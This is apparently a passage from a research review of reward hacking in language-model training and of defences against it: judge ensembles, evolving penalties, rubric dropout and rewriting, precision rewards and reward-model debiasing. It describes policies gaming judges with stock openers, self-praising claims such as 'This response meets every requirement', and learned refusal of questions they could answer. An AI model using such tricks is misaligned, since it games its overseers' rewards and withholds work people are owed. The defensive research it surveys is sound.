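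| Four public reward models | 12.9% to 30.3% |

Averaging seems to have made the preference more consistent, not larger. The "AI" version scored an average of 0.61 points higher with the ordinary model and 0.64 points higher with the averaged one. But the averaged model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.97, compared with 1.68 for the ordinary model, so other differences hid the preference less often. This comparison is rough because the two models' scores may be on different scales. In reinforcement learning with the averaged model, the share of responses that mentioned "AI" rose to 100 percent.

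All the merged models were trained on the same tampered pairs, so the experiment shows that averaging can't remove a preference that every member learned from the data. It doesn't test an ensemble of dissimilar models. The public models usually scored the plain version higher, and an ensemble that combined them with the tampered model might well have done the same on these matched responses.

Even so, a panel might not have kept the keyword out. When each public model was used to pick the best of up to 16 responses from the tampered policy, the share with "AI" still rose, because the responses containing it were better. The public model Skywork-Reward scored responses with the keyword 4.5 points lower than responses with similar content but no keyword. Among the policy's own responses, however, those with the keyword scored 31 points higher on average. The keyword spread because it accompanied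 good answers, as the printer brand did in the experiment by Lai and colleagues. Hahm and colleagues created the link between the keyword and good answers on purpose, and leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training.

### Panels of unlike judges

Judges from different developers should make more varied mistakes than copies of one model or one judge voting repeatedly. Two studies from 2026 used panels of such judges to provide the reward in training, and both found errors that the judges shared.

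Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics without showing the judge the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that the judge would reply "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. With the policy as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 percent. When training continued far past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with self-assessments such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

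The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four judges: the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The researchers read the outputs and found that the policy had returned to templates that most of the judges scored highly.

This result is more discouraging because the reward was an average of log-probabilities, which falls sharply if even one judge gives "Yes" a very low probability. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.29, whereas the ordinary average is 0.68. A high reward therefore required agreement from nearly every judge.

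Giving the judge some correct answers helped more than adding judges. In runs where the policy judged itself, including the correct answer in 1 percent of the judge's prompts largely prevented the collapse, and including it in 10 percent kept accuracy stable.

The other study concerns judges that wrongly reject answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance also used stricter thresholds. At the strictest threshold, a judge accepted only 35 percent of the untrained policy's answers.

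The training set included twelve questions about capitals of former states that the policy answered correctly. One strict judge rejected eleven of these answers, so answering earned an average reward of 0.08, far less than saying "I don't know". After training, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B said "I don't know" to 98 percent of new questions about former-state capitals it had known before training. When the researchers blocked the phrase, it answered 94 percent of the refused questions correctly.

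A panel didn't solve the problem, because the judges rejected many of the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. Training with a majority vote of five judges, at the same strictness, made the two policies refuse to give 85 and 95 percent of the former-state capitals they could previously name. Strictness alone explains part of this, since random rejections that produced equally frequent abstention made the Qwen policy refuse 19 percent and the Llama policy 50 percent.

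Yue and Vance also found that a judge's errors spread to new questions only when they followed a pattern. When a judge accepted an isolated wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question and little else changed. But when a judge rewarded long answers, the policy gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs, because length doesn't depend on the question. Stock phrases should spread in the same way, so if all the judges on a panel reward one, it is likely to affect far more responses than a factual error they share.

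### Cost and the choice of members

Every extra judge has to grade every response. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, one pass through the 117,000 prompts, with eight responses to each, would take 936,000 gradings with one judge and about 3.7 million with four. The judges can run at the same time, but that requires enough hardware.

Four judges may also provide much less information than their number suggests. Afrin and Shihab calculate the effective number of independent judges from the average correlation $\rho$ between their errors:

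$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

In one of their audits, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of reward models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The reward models may be more independent than estimated, because the audit used another learned model as its standard of quality, and any noise in that standard looks like an error that all the reward models share.

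A second audit used mathematics problems with known answers. Five judges scored 32 responses to each problem, and each rule for combining their scores selected the response with the highest combined score. The five-judge mean selected a correct response 10 percent of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. No other rule did clearly better, including the minimum and a penalty for disagreement. Only about 3 percent of the responses were correct, and only 41 percent of the problems had a correct response among the 32, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the rules.

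Ensembles take less compute when their members share most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on a single network, which reduced over-optimisation compared with an ordinary reward model. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles whose members each have a small set of extra weights resist reward hacking better than ensembles with only separate output layers. Members that share a network probably have more biases in common than members that are separate networks.

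A developer who suspects that a phrase inflates reward can measure how much it raises each candidate judge's scores before paying for a panel. For flattery, the results from Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest combining LLM judges with reward models, which didn't share the judges' preference for it. Biases about hedging would be harder to fix this way, because all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favoured confident wrong answers.

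## What other defences have been tried?

Besides KL penalties and reward ensembles, researchers have tried changing the reward during training by adding penalties or rewriting the rubric. They have also tried correcting the scores of an existing reward model. Several of these methods slowed or prevented the decline in quality late in training, and one stopped an opening phrase from spreading. However, researchers counted phrases in only a few of the tests.

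### Penalties written during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for tricks while the policy was learning them. Every five steps, this auditor was given 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their rewards and which ones had scored above their group's average. It looked for flaws that the reward model seemed to reward, and described each one so that a judge could check for it in a single response. Its instructions listed "formulaic openers and closers", padding, stacked questions and templated structure among the typical tricks.

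A proposed penalty needed evidence from at least two prompts, and a further check discarded duplicates. At most one new penalty joined the list each time. A smaller model then checked every response against the list, and the reward became

$$r(x, y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda\, n(x, y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of penalties the response triggers, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A penalty left the list when none of the sampled responses triggered it any more.

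The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, writing counselling replies and writing short stories. A separate benchmark scored quality from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

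GLM 5.2 was both the auditor and the benchmark judge, so the same biases could have influenced the audits and the benchmark scores. But when two other models regraded the counselling conversations, the penalised policy's lead late in training was at least as large as under GLM 5.2.

With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. With penalties, it grew in the same way until step 47, when the list of penalties gained an entry for casual filler openings, with "Okay, so" as an example. The timing is good evidence that a penalty can stop an opener that has already begun to spread during training.

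The auditor kept finding flaws until step 187, 20 in total. They included disclaimers before an observation and reassurance that an exercise wouldn't be a burden. Five of the 20 concerned unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques, so the policy may have reworded a penalised habit, or the duplicate check may have missed the overlap. By the end, replies from the penalised policy showed fewer than two of the listed flaws on average, compared with more than four for the unpenalised policy.

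Baldo and colleagues print four pairs of replies from the end of training. Three of the unpenalised replies begin with "Okay". None of the penalised ones do, but one begins with "Got it." and another with "That makes a lot of sense." A short acknowledgement suits counselling, and four examples are too few to show whether these openers had replaced "Okay".

The size of the penalty matters too. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, an opener with an uplift of 0.3 lowers the policy's reward by 0.2 overall, but one with an uplift of 0.8 still raises it by 0.3. The study doesn't report the uplift of "Okay".

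### Retraining the reward model on the same tricks

The researchers also used the penalty list to try to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a high-scoring response that triggered no penalties and a rejected response that triggered at least one, then added them to the original 30,000 or so and retrained. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set (78.6 percent against 78.5), and a policy trained against it still improved on the counselling benchmark and then declined.

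The researchers' list of tricks found with the new reward model again includes stacked questions, restatements of the patient's words and lectures on clinical reasons. This suggests more continuity than their description of the tricks as mostly different from the earlier ones. Curt sign-offs such as "Night." are new, and filler openings like "Okay" are absent. Retraining may therefore have removed these openings, as it did for judges retrained on empty openers, but the study doesn't report how often the new policy used them.

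Longer conversations did not solve the problem either. A reward model that scores a single reply can't detect that the policy opens every reply the same way, so the researchers let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and showed the reward model the earlier ones. Without penalties, quality again rose and then fell.

### Hiding parts of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every training step. At least three criteria always remain, and all responses to one prompt are scored on the same ones, so their rewards stay comparable. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

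The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria hidden | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
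| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout, which hides some of the criteria, slowed the decline without preventing it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 with none hidden. Hiding 60 percent of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than hiding none.

Nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, where two runs with half the criteria hidden averaged 26.2 and 23.1 percent late in training. The run without dropout averaged 23.2 percent. Variation of this size could explain the medical gain in the table, but the science gain is more than twice as large.

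The study didn't count stock phrases, but a simple calculation suggests that dropout would affect some much more than others. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, a stock disclaimer that satisfies one of them adds 0.1 to the reward. With five criteria hidden at random, it adds 0.2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. Dropout makes the reward for the disclaimer noisier, which may slow its spread. But if "This response meets every requirement" leads the judge to mark every criterion as met, the response gets full marks whichever five are hidden.

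Rubrics also contain overlapping criteria. If two criteria require the same warning and each is independently hidden 50 percent of the time, both are hidden only 25 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried hiding similar criteria together, which raised the late score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The largest gain is doubtful because an earlier pair of runs in the same setting gave the opposite result.

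### Rewriting the rubric

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, change the criteria themselves. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a good answer to each prompt, called an anchor, with the rubric in view. The researchers kept 9,000 prompts whose anchors two stronger models had both accepted. Each time a prompt comes up in training, the procedure is as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses, and a judge scores them with the prompt's current rubric.
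2. The judge compares the highest-scoring response with the anchor. For each criterion the response met, it decides whether the response met it in substance or through a loophole.
3. If it finds a loophole, it rewrites the criterion or adds a ban. Any later response that breaks a ban gets a reward of zero.
4. If it finds none, it turns the largest difference in quality between the two responses into a sharper criterion.

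The judge's instructions give appended self-praise as an example of a loophole. The study's list of banned tricks also includes comments on the response itself, such as "The assistant has demonstrated excellent skills". CARE can therefore detect self-assessments, but the study doesn't report how common they were before or after the bans.

In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the policy's win rate against the anchors rose from 24 percent at step 100 to 45 percent at step 300. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general rules against hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. Two frontier models both agreed with 95.2 percent of CARE's decisions about loopholes when the judge had an anchor for comparison, but with only 65.3 percent when it had none.

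CARE could be slow to stop stock phrases, though the study doesn't test this. Each repair applies to one prompt's rubric and takes effect the next time that prompt comes up, about 94 steps later. A phrase that works on every prompt could keep earning reward on thousands of others until the judge caught it on each. Penalties that apply to every prompt, like those of Baldo and colleagues, avoid this delay. CARE also made each training step 41 percent slower.

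Developers can also repair rubrics before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. A second model confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric until the response loses marks. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better response in 77.1 percent of pairs, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. Reinforcement learning with the repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The flaw has to reduce quality substantially, so an empty compliment before a good answer wouldn't count.

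### Charging for unneeded text

Rubrics rarely penalise extra text. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) add such a penalty in *Eat Your Precision*. A language model splits the response into sentences and discards greetings, headings and transitions. For each criterion the judge accepted, the model then finds the sentences that met it and divides one point of credit equally among them, so repeating a point leaves each sentence with less credit. Sentences with enough credit count as necessary, and a separate check looks for factual errors.

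Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Recall, $R$, is the ordinary rubric score. In its simplest form, the reward is

$$r = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a response has ten sentences, eight of them necessary and correct, and a rubric score of 0.60. Its reward is 0.69. The policy then adds ten more sentences, only one of which is useful, and the rubric score rises to 0.65. Precision drops from 0.80 to 0.45, so the reward falls to 0.53, whereas the ordinary rubric reward would have risen.

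The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, and GPT-5.4 compared its answers with those of the untrained model.

| Reward | Rubric score | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric with two general rules | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Precision and recall | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

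The two general rules required every part of the response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They barely helped, probably because they were only two criteria among many. The precision reward made a large difference and lowered the rubric score only slightly.

In one example, the policy trained on the rubric alone answered a question about coughing, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, then answered and signed off again several times. The policy trained with the precision reward answered once. This is encouraging, but Ryu and colleagues didn't measure how often either policy used such closings.

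The method could fail to remove stock phrases in two ways. First, it discards greetings before calculating precision, so "Great question!" doesn't lower precision, while the rubric score still depends on the whole response. Second, a self-assessment might earn credit, because the model that assigns credit is instructed to accept the judge's verdicts even where it would have decided differently. If the judge accepts a criterion because the response claims to contain a derivation, the claim gets the credit for that criterion. The factual check may not help, because its instructions treat comments on the answer itself as having nothing to check.

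### Correcting the reward model's scores

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* changes how an existing reward model scores responses, without retraining it. The researchers chose five features: length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words shared with the question. They used 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature. They then fixed those neurons, less than 2 percent of the total, at their median activity whenever the model scored a response.

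To test the correction, they had two reward models pick the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained language models on these pairs. Without the correction, in 67.6 percent of the pairs where the number of exclamation marks differed, the smaller reward model preferred the response with more of them. The correction reduced this to 61.9 percent. For the larger reward model, the correction raised the rate from 52.0 to 53.0 percent.

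The correction barely changed what the trained model wrote. With the smaller reward model, Gemma 2 averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per response without the correction and 0.49 with it.

Two older methods that correct only for length gave averages of 0.66 and 0.62. The pairs chosen with these methods favoured exclamation marks less than the uncorrected pairs did, so the training data don't explain why suppressing one bias appeared to strengthen another. That increase also didn't occur with the larger reward model. The policy was trained on fixed pairs, so it couldn't try new phrases and have them scored. Reinforcement learning against the corrected reward models would be a harder test.

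### Removing the text before grading

If a developer knows which phrases are suspect, a program can delete them before the judge reads the response, so they no longer raise the reward.

The precision calculation by Ryu and colleagues comes close to scoring only trimmed responses, but their judge still reads the greetings when it scores the rubric. Biddulph and Carroll hid a model's commentary from a second judge to measure hacking, not to supply the training reward. Neither experiment shows what a policy would learn if every score came from a trimmed response.

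Removing a phrase stops it from earning reward but doesn't penalise the policy for using it. If 60 percent of responses already begin with "Okay", the policy gains nothing by dropping it, so the habit could remain unless a KL penalty reduced it. A phrase could also keep spreading if it happened to accompany better answers.

A fixed list of phrases to remove would miss paraphrases. A language model could look for them, but the policy could then learn whatever wording that model misses. Some claims are also part of a useful sentence, as in "The partition function, derived in full above, gives a probability of 1/6." Deleting that sentence to remove the claim would also remove the result. Removal would do little about refusals that cite an invented rule, because the whole response is the trick.

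Deleting too much can also remove text the reader needs, such as a medical warning. If the program removes "I'm not sure, but", the judge grades a confident answer that the policy never gave. The judge also doesn't receive the deleted text, so the policy could put false statements there without losing reward.

A response that consists only of an opener would leave nothing to grade. Judges sometimes accept empty responses, so the program itself would have to give such a response a reward of zero.

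### How much each defence needs to know

| Defence | What the developer must know beforehand | Tested on phrases? | What the policy did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving penalties | Examples of the kinds of trick | Yes, on "Okay" | Kept some habits at lower rates, and new ones appeared |
| Hiding criteria | Nothing about the trick | No | Quality still declined, but less |
| Rewriting rubrics against anchors | Examples of tricks, and a good answer to each prompt | Banned self-praise, but no rates reported | Kept improving to step 300; new tricks not tracked |
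| Repairing rubrics before training | Nothing about the trick | No | New tricks not tracked |
| Charging for unneeded text | Nothing about the trick | No, only on length and quality | Wrote shorter answers; new tricks not tracked |
| Correcting neurons | The exact feature | Only on exclamation marks | Could not search for new tricks |
| Removing text | The phrase, or its kind | Not in the experiments above | Unknown |

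Retraining judges on empty openers and adding rubric rules against self-praise also depend on knowing what kind of phrase to target. Ensembles and a warm start by distillation don't require this knowledge.

A defence can target a known phrase precisely, but the developer has to find the phrase first. Penalties written during training make this easier, because the auditor needs only a few examples of what to look for. They can't be applied until the habit appears in sampled responses, though, and by then the policy has already begun to learn it. Hiding criteria or deducting reward for unneeded text can work from the first training step, but may not remove short compliments.

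It is harder to compare how often policies moved to another trick. They appear to have done so most under Baldo and colleagues' method because that study published a dated list of new tricks. The other studies mainly reported scores, which could have stayed about the same when a policy adopted a new opener.
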